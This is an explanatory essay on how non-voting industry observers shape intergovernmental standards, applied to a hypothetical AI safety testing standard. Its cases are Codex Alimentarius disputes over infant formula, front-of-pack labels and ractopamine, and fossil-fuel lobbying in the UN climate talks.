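# How industry observers without a vote influence intergovernmental AI safety standards

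## What an observer may do in an intergovernmental body

Governments make many international rules in standing organisations, such as UN agencies, and at regular conferences of the treaties they have joined. Many of these bodies also admit observers from outside government, including scientists, campaigners, trade unions, companies and industry associations. Observers can usually attend meetings and often speak or submit papers, but they cannot vote. Such bodies are now starting to take up AI safety, and one proposal would make AI companies observers in an international network of government AI institutes.

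Industry observers influence standards mostly through the work that comes before a decision. A company without a vote can help suggest the topic, find the facts and write the text.

### Who takes part, and what they adopt

An *observer* is a participant that an intergovernmental body admits without giving it a vote. A *member* is a government, or the European Union, with the right to take part in decisions; treaties call a member a *party*. A *national delegation* consists of the people a government registers to represent it, who may include company employees. *Consensus* means that a body adopts a text without a vote when no member formally objects, even if some members disagree with it.

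A *declaration of interest* is a signed statement of a participant's employer, funding and financial ties. Without one, a list of delegates may show little more than names and countries. At the 2023 meeting of the International Seabed Authority, the UN body that writes the rules for seabed mining, China did not list its delegates' affiliations. Reporters at Climate Home News (2023) had to work out that at least two came from state-owned companies exploring the seabed.

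The texts that governments adopt also differ in force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A voluntary standard sets out a technical method or requirement and isn't binding by itself, though a legislature can write it into law and a buyer can write it into a contract. A norm is looser still. It is a shared expectation about how states or companies behave, and breaking it damages a reputation but brings no legal penalty. Companies probably have the most to contribute to standards, which depend on technical detail that their engineers often know better than diplomats do.

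### One standard from proposal to adoption

Suppose an intergovernmental body with 60 members sets out to write a voluntary standard for testing, before release, how much a general-purpose AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Several governments want an independent laboratory to run the test. A large AI developer, attending as an observer, would rather test its own models and report the results. The body is invented, but its procedure is close to that of a real one.

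The standard starts as a proposal, which the developer cannot submit alone. Under the rules of procedure of Codex Alimentarius, the food-standards programme that two UN agencies run jointly, members may request agenda items, but observers have no such right. The developer therefore needs a government to make the proposal, and it can give a friendly ministry a finished discussion paper with the title and scope already in it. A proposal for a standard on "developers' testing procedures" partly settles who will do the testing. Influence at this stage is easy to miss afterwards. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who sees a proposal pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they had shaped its contents before it appeared.

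The members accept the proposal and give it to a working group, which meets mostly online and can include observers. Codex Alimentarius (2026) invited members and observers to join an electronic working group on food additives, which planned to circulate two drafts internally before sending out a text for formal comment. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency and one of Codex's two parent organisations, presents these groups as a way for observer organisations to contribute even if they do not attend the meetings.

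The developer's main asset in the working group is its data on how long a proper test takes, what it costs, and how often two runs of the same test disagree. The developer has run many such tests, while most delegates have run none. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) describes the relationship as a trade in which officials get information they cannot easily produce themselves and outside groups get access. Officials know that the information may be slanted, but checking it is expensive, so they accept some risk of bias, and the information changes their decision. To test this idea, Tallberg and his colleagues approached 900 organisations active in five international bodies, including business associations, and 423 completed the survey. Answers from groups at the UN and its environment programme supported the argument, but those from groups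 at three regional organisations supported it only partly. A weakness of the survey is that each group rated its own impact, on a scale from 1 to 10.

The chair then writes a first draft: "An independent laboratory shall carry out the test." The developer suggests inserting "or qualified staff of the developer following a documented procedure" after "laboratory". These ten words would let the developer run the test itself, which is all it wanted. A chair who has a deadline and no alternative wording may well keep them.

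The draft now goes to all members and observers for written comments. The developer sends its own, and it can also brief ministries whose comments will carry more weight. In *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors*, Rietig (2011) studied academics at the UN climate talks through interviews, a survey and her own attendance, and found that their input had most influence before a government had fixed its national position. Academics are not companies, but a delegate with written instructions has little room to be persuaded by either. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Information for delegates*, comments that arrive after the deadline may not get full consideration because other delegations may lack the time or expertise to study them, which favours organisations that employ specialists.

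All 60 members meet at the plenary. Observers may speak there. In Codex, they speak after the members. But the developer's own remarks probably matter less than what it has already asked a delegation to say. If one government moves to delete the ten words, the developer can ask another to oppose the deletion.

A company can also escape an observer's limits by joining a national delegation. In February 2019 the head of the mining company DeepGreen addressed the Seabed Authority's Council. The text of his speech, *Address to ISA Council* (Barron, 2019), identifies him as both the company's chief executive and a "Member of the Nauru Delegation". Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsored the company's subsidiary. Private companies have no official way to take part in the Authority's talks on their own, so they routinely join national delegations. A lead negotiator told Climate Home News that industry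 representatives joined the small-room negotiations for the first time in July 2023. Campaign groups, which had observer status, sat outside.

Only members can adopt a text. The body then publishes an official report of the meeting. In Codex, these reports usually summarise views without naming the delegations that held them, so the report may not show where the ten words came from.

### Why one sympathetic government is worth so much

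Under consensus, the developer needs only one government in the imaginary body to block a text it dislikes, whereas it would need 30 if the body decided by simple majority and every member voted.

A single objection can weaken an agreement, as a conference in Geneva showed in November 2026. States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, were deciding whether to negotiate legal rules on autonomous weapons. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, writes Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition. The conference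 had already stalled on its first day over a dispute about observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The objectors there were military powers with large stakes of their own. A company has to find a government willing to object on its behalf, and a government that objects alone will lose goodwill it may need later. One objector can block or weaken a text but cannot get its own adopted, since any other member can object to that. Consensus therefore suits a company that prefers a weak rule or none much better than one that wants a rule quickly, as some seabed miners did.

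A delegation friendly to a developer can win changes to the wording by threatening to object. Most delegations would rather accept ten extra words than lose two years' work, so the friendly delegation need not carry out the threat.

### Presence, uptake and decisive influence

Evidence about industry's role comes in three grades, and much of the argument over corporate lobbying results from confusing them. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about environmental groups, complain that studies have often confused influence with access, activities or resources.

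*Presence* means that industry took part. Climate Home News counted at least 33 executives and employees of companies directly involved in deep-sea mining in national delegations at the Seabed Authority in July 2023. Yet the members put off adopting mining regulations until 2025, which disappointed Barron and Nauru's officials, who had been pressing for them.

*Uptake* means that industry's wording or position appears in the result. For example, uptake has occurred if the ten words in the developer's submission later appear in the published standard. Real cases are seldom this clear, and even the origin of a text can be disputed. Laboratories measure the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with machines that puff in a fixed way, and critics claimed that every standard for these machines stemmed from a method the tobacco industry had developed unilaterally in its own research centre. Baker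 (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, disputed that account and accused the critics of quoting selectively from company memos.

*Decisive influence* means that the result would have differed without industry. Suppose a ministry's files show that it told its delegate to support independent laboratories, reversed the instruction after meeting the developer, and then raised an objection that alone kept the ten words in. Researchers rarely have evidence that strong. Dür cites a well-known study by Maria Green Cowles, which credits a group of large European companies with helping to bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles relied on the group's access to leaders, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. These are good reasons to suspect influence, but all three could also hold if governments were already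 moving in the same direction.

Other scholars use a similar scale. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) defines influence as intentionally passing on information that alters negotiators' behaviour. Rietig describes a later version of this framework, which rates a group's influence as low when it tried but achieved nothing, medium when it shaped the negotiating process, and high when its participation can also be linked to the outcome.

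The last step, showing that a company changed a government's position, is the hardest because the two may want the same thing for separate reasons. At the 2023 seabed meeting, Nauru opposed a formal discussion of a moratorium on mining, and Barron, by then head of The Metals Company, sat in its delegation. Nauru might have taken the same position without him, because it has few natural resources on land and hoped to gain from the mining it sponsored. A government that has already made up its mind may also recruit a company to supply the arguments. As Tallberg and colleagues point out in a footnote, an outcome may match an actor's preferences even if the actor did nothing to shape it. Better evidence of influence would be a government that changed its position after the company approached it, while similar governments without that contact did not.

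The opposite mistake, missing real influence, is just as possible. A company that lost may still have prevented a worse outcome, and a government may concede before anyone lobbies it because it expects a fight. Dür concludes that tracing each step of a decision tends to understate influence, because talks behind closed doors leave gaps in the record, while comparing outcomes with preferences tends to overstate it. Asking the participants is not much more reliable. In European trade policy, campaigners and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power. Dür recommends combining methods and accepting that their results will sometimes conflict.

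### Why AI developers are a hard case

AI developers hold much of the knowledge about the systems that governments want to govern. Industry built nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*. The paper sees this split between those with authority and those with capability as the main difficulty of AI governance. In the invented working group, the delegates would ask the developer how well its models can be tested and would have few ways to check the answer. In *regulatory capture*, an industry comes to dominate the officials who are supposed to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this danger grows where innovation is rapid, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all of those conditions.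 Excluding the developers would remove their lobbying but also much of the evidence, and a testing standard written without that evidence might measure the wrong thing.

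## Food companies in Codex Alimentarius standard-setting

Food regulators came to depend on companies' technical knowledge long before AI regulators did. Codex Alimentarius, which the FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up in 1963, lets industry associations take part as observers but leaves decisions to governments. Researchers have counted who attends two of its committees and traced several disputed provisions to their agreed wording, so readers can compare what companies asked for with what they got.

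### Members, observers and the eight steps

Codex has 189 members (188 countries and the European Union), which meet as the Codex Alimentarius Commission. Specialised committees do most of the drafting. The programme aims to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade, and most of its bitter disputes arise where these aims conflict.

Codex has more observers than members. Codex Alimentarius' *Observers* lists 246, of which 171 are non-governmental organisations, a category that includes trade associations, charities and scientific societies. Only international organisations can apply, so a single company cannot. The Codex secretariat and the legal offices of its parent organisations, the FAO and WHO, examine each application, and a committee of members makes a recommendation to the heads of the FAO and WHO. An organisation that already has official relations with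 the FAO or WHO only has to fill in the form.

Pereira's 2008 legal study, *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, describes the normal eight-step route to a Codex standard. The Commission agrees to start work (step 1), and the secretariat collects scientific advice (step 2). Members and observers comment on a proposed draft (step 3), the committee in charge amends it (step 4), and the Commission adopts it as a draft standard (step 5). A second round of comments and amendments follows (steps 6 and 7) before the Commission adopts the final text (step 8). The requests for comments cover a draft's possible effect on economic interests, so members and observers can object openly on commercial grounds.

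Scientific advice for Codex standards usually comes from joint FAO/WHO expert committees. For milk products, however, the procedure Pereira describes had the secretariat seek advice from the International Dairy Federation, an observer that represents the dairy sector. Pereira also notes that the Commission has very little left to discuss when a standard reaches it, because Codex's own committees have already dealt with the controversial points. A company that wants to change a text therefore has the most to gain in those committees.

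The Commission may vote on a standard only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. Each member then has one vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast is enough to adopt the standard. Members can choose a secret ballot, as they did for the standard on growth hormones in beef in 1995.

### How trade law gives voluntary standards force

Codex cannot make any country apply its standards, but two agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its members and judges their disputes, gave the standards legal weight in 1995. The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures covers food safety and names Codex. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers other product requirements, including most labels, and refers to international standards in general. A government whose food rules follow Codex is fairly safe from a legal challenge, while one with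 stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically if another member complains.

Thow, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling*, describe the result as a minimum that became a maximum. Codex presents its standards as a basis for stricter national ones, but the WTO's wording discourages countries from setting them. Pereira goes further and argues that the WTO's appeal judges have made it "virtually impossible" for national regulators to set higher levels of protection.

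A large market can keep its own rule even after losing a WTO case. The United States and Canada won a case against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef and in 1999 obtained permission to retaliate (Smythe, 2024, *Industrial meat in Canada, growth promoters, and the struggle over international food*). The EU kept its ban, and the two countries eventually dropped their sanctions in return for a larger duty-free quota for beef produced without hormones.

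A small country could hardly hold out for so long. Smythe argues that the threat of a trade dispute gives smaller countries a strong incentive to adopt Codex standards, and gives exporting countries and their industries an equally strong incentive to shape them. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) write in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* that low- and middle-income countries often copy Codex texts word for word into national law. Companies can also use the texts outside the WTO. Four people whom Thow and colleagues interviewed had seen industry tell governments that a health measure broke Codex rules when the legal position was unclear.

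One sentence in a Codex standard can spare a company from lobbying dozens of national governments separately. A voluntary standard for testing AI models would become similarly valuable if trade agreements or national laws referred to it.

### Industry advisers inside national delegations

Company employees on a national delegation sit among the governments, not apart from them as associations attending as observers do. Each country decides whom to bring, and *Attendance at Codex sessions* (2024), from New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, explains in some detail how New Zealand does this.

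New Zealand's head of delegation chooses the delegates, who are officials, and the advisers, who are from outside government and may come from companies or consumer groups. Advisers sit with the officials and pay their own expenses. They may address the meeting only if the head of delegation asks them to, and they may not vote. They must act in good faith and promote New Zealand's interests. Applicants disclose their own interests and, if chosen, sign a statement accepting the conditions. Before taking advisers, the head of delegation is supposed to consider whether a written comment or a consultation beforehand would work as well, and how many outsiders a balanced delegation would need.

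These rules limit what an adviser can do in front of the meeting, but they have much less effect on what happens at the delegation's own table. When another country proposes an amendment, the head of the delegation may have a few minutes to decide whether to object, and the adviser in the next seat may be the only one who knows how it would affect a factory. That knowledge is a good reason to have advisers, and it also gives them influence. The rule on expenses probably favours companies, even though it looks neutral, because they can afford the travel more easily than consumer groups can.

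The duty to promote New Zealand's interests may not restrain a dairy company much either, since New Zealand exports a lot of milk. Lobbyists who attend the UN climate conferences on government badges use a similar route.

### Formula for older babies and toddlers

In 2010 New Zealand proposed revising the 1987 Codex standard for follow-up formula. Manufacturers sell this formula for babies from six months and related products for children up to three years. The WHO considers both unnecessary and regards them as breast-milk substitutes, whose marketing it wants governments to restrict. The revision went to the Committee on Nutrition and Foods for Special Dietary Uses (the nutrition committee).

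Two teams of researchers have counted participants using the lists in the committee's meeting reports. In the count for 2015 to 2019, about 63 of some 221 people on national delegations in an average year, or 28.5 percent, came from the food industry. Health ministries supplied 48, other ministries 82, and civil-society groups between two and three. Industry accounted for 70.8 percent of the observers, and non-industry NGOs for 13.8 percent. In at least four delegations the only delegate came from a food company or association, so industry alone represented the government at that meeting.

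Across 11 sessions from 2009 to 2019, researchers found companies or business associations on the delegations of 30 of the 37 members that attended most regularly. On average, they made up 73 percent of the French delegation and 68 percent of the German one. Of the 67 observer organisations, 40 were business associations. Only 11 observers sent written comments at every stage of the review, and the researchers classed all 11 as representing some branch of industry.

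This is solid evidence that industry was present, and the true numbers may be higher. At one session, Vietnam listed 11 delegates without naming their employers. An internet search showed that five of them worked in industry, which brought industry's share of that delegation to at least 12 out of 21. People also moved between industry and government roles. One member of Russia's delegation represented an industrialists' union in 2016 and the government from 2017 to 2019.

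Attending meetings did not always bring success. One example is the committee's longest argument, which was about cross-promotion, the use of one product to advertise another. Many manufacturers label their infant formula 1, the follow-up product 2 and the toddler milk 3, often under the same brand and in similar packaging. Advertising the toddler milk then promotes the infant formula too, which some countries ban companies from advertising.

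The committee at first agreed to a draft that prohibited cross-promotion by name. In 2017 the International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), which represents the formula makers at Codex, objected that restrictions on text, images and colours were "very subjective and open to different interpretations". The United States argued that no Codex text defined cross-promotion and that the term could create unnecessary barriers to trade. WHO guidance from 2016 defined the term, but the committee did not agree to use that definition.

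In 2019 the Codex committee on food labelling accepted that Codex had no clear definition of "cross-promotion", and Australia proposed different wording. Eleven countries that had supported prohibiting cross-promotion by name, including Kenya, Mali and Norway, agreed to remove the term "in the spirit of compromise". The agreed text still forbids cross-promotional images, text, statements and numbers on formula for older infants.

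ISDI's side therefore got the term removed but lost much of the substance, which counts as partial uptake. Nobody has shown that the association's influence was decisive, because the United States and the EU raised similar objections and had their own dairy exports to protect. The researchers could not establish why Mali and Burkina Faso, whose delegations that year consisted of ministry officials, changed their minds. Earlier in 2019, Burkina Faso had described cross-promotion as "purely and simply, a commercial strategy that compromises consumers".

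Industry lost on other provisions. ISDI and several exporting countries, including the United States and Australia, wanted to delete a ban on adding sucrose and fructose to the product for young children, but by the end of 2019 the committee had kept it. ISDI also wanted a footnote to require that low-protein formulas be "scientifically substantiated" instead of "clinically evaluated", which would have let manufacturers rely on weaker evidence. The committee kept clinical evaluation and assigned it to national or regional authorities.

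Companies also disagreed with one another. Dairy producers pressed for a higher maximum level of protein, which comes from milk, while makers of plant-based ingredients had other preferences. The committee chose the lower maximum for older infants. Officials can question a divided industry more easily because each side has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's evidence.

The Commission adopted the revised standard on 28 November 2023, after more than ten years of committee work, according to Codex Alimentarius' *The fire must start within the countries*. The 1987 standard remained in place for most of that time, so manufacturers that preferred the old rules benefited from the delay, whether or not they caused it.

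### Warning labels on the front of packets

Between 2016 and 2021 the Codex labelling committee negotiated guidelines for nutrition labels on the front of food packets. These labels affect almost everyone who sells processed food, whereas infant formula concerns a handful of large companies. Chile requires black stop signs on foods high in sugar, salt or fat, while Australia has a voluntary system of health stars and several European countries use a colour-coded score.

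Boatwright and colleagues counted participants at the committee's five sessions between 2016 and 2023 and analysed 60 documents to see who had argued for what. Health ministries were less common here than in the nutrition committee, as was industry, at least inside the delegations.

| Average share of people on national delegations | Nutrition committee, 2015–2019 | Labelling committee, 2016–2023 |
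|---|---|---|
| Ministries other than health | 37.2% | 59.8% |
| Food industry | 28.5% | 16.1% |
| Health ministries | 21.9% | 13.5% |
| Civil-society groups | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Others | 11.3% | 9.4% |

Most observers represented industry. The paper puts industry's share at 84.2 percent in the abstract and 63.1 percent in the results, and does not explain the difference. By either figure, industry had at least six times as many representatives as civil society. Seven industry organisations attended all five sessions, and no civil-society organisation did.

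Over the whole period, Coca-Cola also had people on the delegations of 16 countries and Nestlé on those of 10. Thailand's delegations included 15 different companies and associations. Costa Rica, Mozambique and Malaysia each sent at least one delegation made up only of industry representatives.

The main dispute was over warnings such as "high in sugar". The Institute of Food Technologists, an observer, said labels should give "constructive nutritional help, not warnings". Other industry observers wanted labels to show good qualities as well as bad ones, and some argued warnings would discriminate against particular foods. The International Dairy Federation asked the committee to keep the principles "high level and not too specific".

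Consumer and health groups replied that shoppers understand a warning at a glance, whereas a label highlighting fibre can make a sugary cereal look healthy. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, doubted that manufacturers would voluntarily print a label that discouraged people from buying. The working group reported that 12 countries supported including warnings and 14 members, counting the EU, did not, but it did not name most of them.

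The guidelines settle less than either side wanted. They allow symbols, graphics and text that describe a food's overall nutritional value or particular nutrients, but neither endorse warnings nor rule them out. A scheme must be based on "scientifically valid consumer research". Infant formula, follow-up formula and foods for special medical purposes are exempt, and governments may exempt other foods.

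The guidelines took up some of what industry had asked for. Trade associations wanted broad principles and scientific backing, and got both. ISDI, the United States and New Zealand wanted each country to define sports foods for itself, and the guidelines allow it. But opponents of warning labels failed to exclude them, so Chile can keep its stop-sign labels without contradicting Codex.

The exemption for infant formula shows how an outcome can be misleading about who had influence. Formula makers wanted the exemption because, in ISDI's view, the labels would discriminate against special foods. The International Baby Food Action Network, a fierce critic of the industry, also wanted formula exempted, because it feared that a favourable label would serve as an advertisement. Someone who compared only ISDI's position with the final text would credit ISDI with the exemption, though the campaigners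 could claim it too.

Boatwright and her colleagues conclude that corporations, rich countries and non-health ministries influenced the guidelines disproportionately. Their evidence is much stronger on participation than on influence. They classed a government as commercial or pro-health by the arguments it used, so a ministry that opposed warnings counted as commercial even if no company had contacted it. They also concede that the link between their findings and the final guidance "may appear unclear". They disclose that Bloomberg Philanthropies paid for the research as part of a wider programme on ultra-processed foods.

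A company employee's seat on a national delegation is weak evidence of influence by itself. Nine Coca-Cola employees attended the 2019 session, including one on Chile's delegation. The study still lists Chile among the countries that argued for public health, and Chile kept its stop-sign warning labels. The employee may have softened something without leaving a trace in the documents, or may have had no effect.

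Interviews can reveal some of what documents leave out. Between July 2017 and April 2018, Thow and colleagues interviewed 28 people familiar with the labelling talks, including staff of international organisations, campaigners, academics and national Codex officials. All the public-health interviewees considered industry strongly influential, but the government officials said industry representatives on delegations did not influence decisions. Each group had a reason to hold its view. No one from industry took part, because every company or association the researchers approached declined or did not reply.

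The interviews are more useful on how lobbying works. One campaigner was told to take her case for labels to health officials, while companies went to trade and industry officials, who often run a country's Codex work. Two interviewees from Latin America described corrupt attempts to stop officials from adopting health policies. Others said companies understood the implications of a Codex text better than many governments did.

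One interviewee thought the labelling talks took place at Codex rather than the WHO, which gives companies less access, because industry feared warning labels. But a consumer federation had itself asked Codex to write a labelling standard in 2016. The federation did complain that the agenda listed the topic under "Other Business and Future Work". It said many government nutrition specialists stayed away because nothing on the agenda appeared to concern nutrition.

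### The ractopamine vote of 2012

Unlike labels and formula, the drug ractopamine came to a close vote. Farmers add it to feed to make pigs and cattle grow leaner, and a little of it remains in the meat. The United States, Canada and Brazil allowed it and wanted Codex to set maximum residue limits, which would make it harder for other countries to refuse their meat. The EU, China and Russia opposed the limits.

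A joint FAO/WHO expert committee had assessed ractopamine and found the proposed residues safe. The EU's own food-safety agency criticised the data in 2009, and China was concerned about residues in organs, which Chinese consumers eat more often. Opponents also raised animal welfare. After Codex failed to agree in 2011, USTR, the US trade office, said it was "extremely disappointed". In The Pig Site's *Codex Fails to Adopt Ractopamine Standards* (2011), the president of Elanco, the drug's manufacturer, said the company was "strongly committed to work on global acceptance of ractopamine".

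The proposed limits came back to the Commission in Rome in July 2012. After further discussion changed nobody's position, Ghana asked for a vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members voted 92 to 41 to use a secret ballot, as the EU had requested, then 68 to 64 to proceed, and finally 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) gives the same final count and adds seven abstentions.

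Industry was present. The US delegation included eight non-governmental advisers, whom the USDA report does not name. Smythe, who observed Codex meetings and interviewed Canadian negotiators, writes that both the American and Canadian delegations had included cattle producers' associations and that the American ones had also included drug companies. *Codex Decides to Move Ahead with Ractopamine Standards* (Weiseman, 2012) reproduces a release in which the National Cattlemen's Beef Association announced that it was attending the Rome meeting and called the result a victory for American cattle producers. Elanco and the US pork industry also welcomed the limits, according to *Elanco and US pork council applaud Codex decision on ractopamine* (Pig Progress).

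The adopted limits gave these companies what they had asked for. The margin was so small that persuading a single government could have changed the result. But the ballot was secret, so nobody can say which governments might have voted differently or whether a company had spoken to them. The US government also had its own reasons to want the limits, though these were largely the sales of American meat producers. When a government defines the national interest as its exporters' income, asking whether industry changed the government's position may not tell us much.

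Under consensus, the EU and its allies could hold up the limits by continuing to object, but in a vote they needed about half the votes, and they fell just short. A company that wants a text adopted may therefore prefer a vote, but it must then win over many governments, including some with little stake in the outcome. A secret ballot frees those governments from pressure at the time and makes any influence on them almost impossible to trace later.

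Victory at Codex also brought the winners less than they had hoped, and Smythe asks whether it was pyrrhic. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained at the time that the limits would make a WTO challenge to the importers' bans much easier to win, but nobody brought one. The EU, China and Russia kept their restrictions, and Smythe reports that most pig farmers in western Canada stopped using ractopamine so they could keep exporting. Brazil later banned the drug.

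Even the US delegation, which had just won, said that votes on standards should remain a rare exception. Consumers International, an observer at the meeting, complained that trade concerns were "trumping science". In November 2023 the Commission voted again, on zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle. Members first voted on whether to proceed and then adopted the residue limits, according to Food Law News' *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2023).

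### What the safeguards changed

Codex Alimentarius' *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?* answers the charge that industry is too powerful by saying that observers contribute expert views and technical knowledge, while members' government-appointed delegations take the final decisions. This is correct about observers, but it leaves out the people from industry whom governments put on those delegations. In the nutrition committee, they made up more than a quarter of the total.

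The admission rules have done little to limit industry's share. They exclude individual companies, but a company can join an association that qualifies. Nestlé belonged to all 22 of ISDI's member associations when researchers checked in 2020, and Danone belonged to 17. The rules require an applicant to be a genuine international organisation working in a relevant field, but they do not set any balance between business and the public interest.

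Letting Codex members speak first probably matters even less. An observer may have to speak when the chair is short of time, but the association has usually sent written comments before the session, and some of its own members may be on a delegation that speaks early. None of the studies of formula or labelling identifies a provision that came out differently because observers spoke last.

Publishing documents has achieved more, though mainly after the event. Without the participant lists and written comments, nobody could have counted Coca-Cola's delegates or followed the argument over cross-promotion. The record still has large gaps. Meeting reports usually don't identify speakers, as with the unnamed countries in the labelling dispute, and delegates don't have to publish their financial interests. The researchers who studied the formula talks had to look into each organisation's background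 themselves and may have missed some links to industry.

The strongest safeguard is the separation of scientific assessment from political decision. Experts on the joint FAO/WHO committees serve as individuals and declare their interests, and governments then decide what to do with their findings. In the ractopamine dispute, this fixed the proposed limits before delegations debated them. Delegations argued about whether to adopt 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, and no exporter tried to negotiate that figure up to the American limits, which were three times as high for beef and five times as high for pork.

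The protection covers only advice from those committees, and governments can also cite studies from elsewhere. In the formula talks, several governments cited a report by an international group of nutrition experts to support lower protein and higher carbohydrate levels. Formula makers including Nestlé and Danone had helped fund the report. Expert assessment also settles little on some questions. A toxicologist can estimate how much of a drug is safe to eat, but whether a packet should warn people about sugar depends partly on what governments think labels are for.

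Baby Milk Action's *To be trustworthy Codex standards should be protected from commercial influence* (2017) reported that the International Baby Food Action Network had called for Codex to separate business associations from public-interest groups. In 2026 Codex still counted both as NGOs in its published total. Separate categories would make the imbalance easier to see, but would not affect company employees on national delegations.

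Boatwright and colleagues recommend that governments exclude companies from their delegations or greatly reduce their number. Each government would have to do this by choice, because Codex has no equivalent of Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco treaty, which obliges governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. A government that still wants the companies' expertise could instead disclose its advisers' interests. New Zealand, for example, already asks prospective advisers about their interests and could publish the answers before each session.

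## Oil, coal and carbon-market lobbies in the UN climate negotiations

Unlike Codex members in the ractopamine dispute, governments in the UN climate talks usually cannot settle disagreements by voting, because they have never agreed on a general voting rule. American industry lobbyists advised the oil exporters that blocked such a rule. The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Its parties meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), which industry associations attend as observers.

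In the 1990s, the main fossil-fuel lobby groups opposed binding limits on emissions in the UN climate talks. Later some companies, including Shell, wanted rules for carbon trading, which lets a country or company pay for emission cuts elsewhere and count them towards its own target. Getting such rules adopted takes the support of nearly all governments, far more than the few needed to block binding limits.

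### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition was the first and largest American coalition against limits on emissions. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructed its history from tax filings, trade-association archives, congressional testimony and interviews. The National Association of Manufacturers, a US business lobby, started the coalition in June 1989 with 16 organisations, and it had 79 two years later. It became a separate body in October 1991 because the Rio conference admitted only recognised non-profit organisations.

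On average, electric utilities made up about 22 percent of the Global Climate Coalition's membership, coal, steel and rail companies another 22 percent, and oil and gas companies 15 percent. However, the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil companies in the coalition from the start. The National Association of Manufacturers paid the coalition's costs until 1994, after which it was funded by members' dues. In 1994, these ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company. The coalition's recorded spending totaled $8.3 million by the time it closed. Brulle could not establish who controlled the coalition.

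The coalition was lobbying the international talks by February 1991, when it called for voluntary measures and stressed the cost of anything stronger. It celebrated when the 1992 convention contained no binding cuts, but Brulle attributes their absence to the US government's demand that they be left out. The coalition had been lobbying Washington since 1989 and may have helped to form the American position, though the treaty is not enough to determine how much.

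The coalition sent 25 people to the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, and again opposed mandatory limits. By then the Clinton administration and many other governments had begun to move towards such limits. The parties adopted the Berlin Mandate, which opened negotiations on numerical limits with deadlines, and the coalition regarded the outcome as a disaster. Its arguments had hardly changed since 1992, but the governments' positions had. This is rough evidence that a large observer delegation could do little without a powerful government on its side.

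The coalition did better at home. Its chief executive at the time said it met members of Congress every week, and it worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel to gather support for a Senate measure opposing any climate accord that didn't require developing countries to cut emissions too, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The measure passed 95 to 0 in July 1997. The coalition and several trade associations then launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty under negotiation, the Kyoto Protocol. The Clinton administration still accepted the treaty in December 1997, but never sent it to the Senate for approval. President George W. Bush's administration withdrew from it in March 2001.

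Brulle quotes talking points that US officials prepared that June for a meeting with the coalition: "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Few lobby groups can cite a government's own papers as evidence of their influence. But officials sometimes flatter visitors, and after the 95–0 vote the protocol had little chance in the Senate whatever the coalition told the president. Bush also made the decision in Washington, where the coalition did not need observer status to lobby.

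### Don Pearlman and the Gulf delegations

The Climate Council worked more directly on the negotiations. It was, in effect, Don Pearlman's organization. Pearlman was a Washington lawyer who had served in the Interior Department under Ronald Reagan, and he followed the climate talks from 1990 until his death in 2005. Press accounts often confuse his group with the Global Climate Coalition, an ally.

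Greenpeace's *Don Pearlman, Climate Council Meeting (7/9/01)* (2001), an archive entry for a US government document, describes the Climate Council's corporate backers as well hidden but lists the coal industry, railways and utilities among the early funders. The Irish Times' *Vagueness is credo of High Priest of the Carbon Club* adds that Exxon, Shell, Texaco and DuPont were clients of Pearlman's law firm, which does not prove that they paid for his climate work. Pearlman had also been a paid adviser to the Saudi and Kuwaiti governments, according to a 2005 Guardian report on US government papers, as reproduced in All Our Yesterdays' blog post *July 9, 2001* (2026).

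If those governments were paying Pearlman for his advice, it is difficult to say who was using whom. Kert Davies, who runs an archive of industry documents on climate, called the Saudis "kind of willing puppets" in *Oil kingdom and a ‘high priest’ stall action for 30 years* (Chemnick, 2018). Others in the same article describe a Saudi government pursuing its own long-term strategy.

*The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how lobbyists from the two groups worked with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations before mobile phones. The lobbyists openly passed notes to delegates during plenary meetings or whispered in their ears, and the delegates then raised objection after objection. Depledge is a Cambridge researcher who once worked for the UN climate secretariat. Environmentalists told Chemnick that they remembered Pearlman proposing text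 and handing out talking points. The German magazine Der Spiegel reported, according to The Irish Times, that a Kuwaiti delegate had submitted amendments in Pearlman's handwriting.

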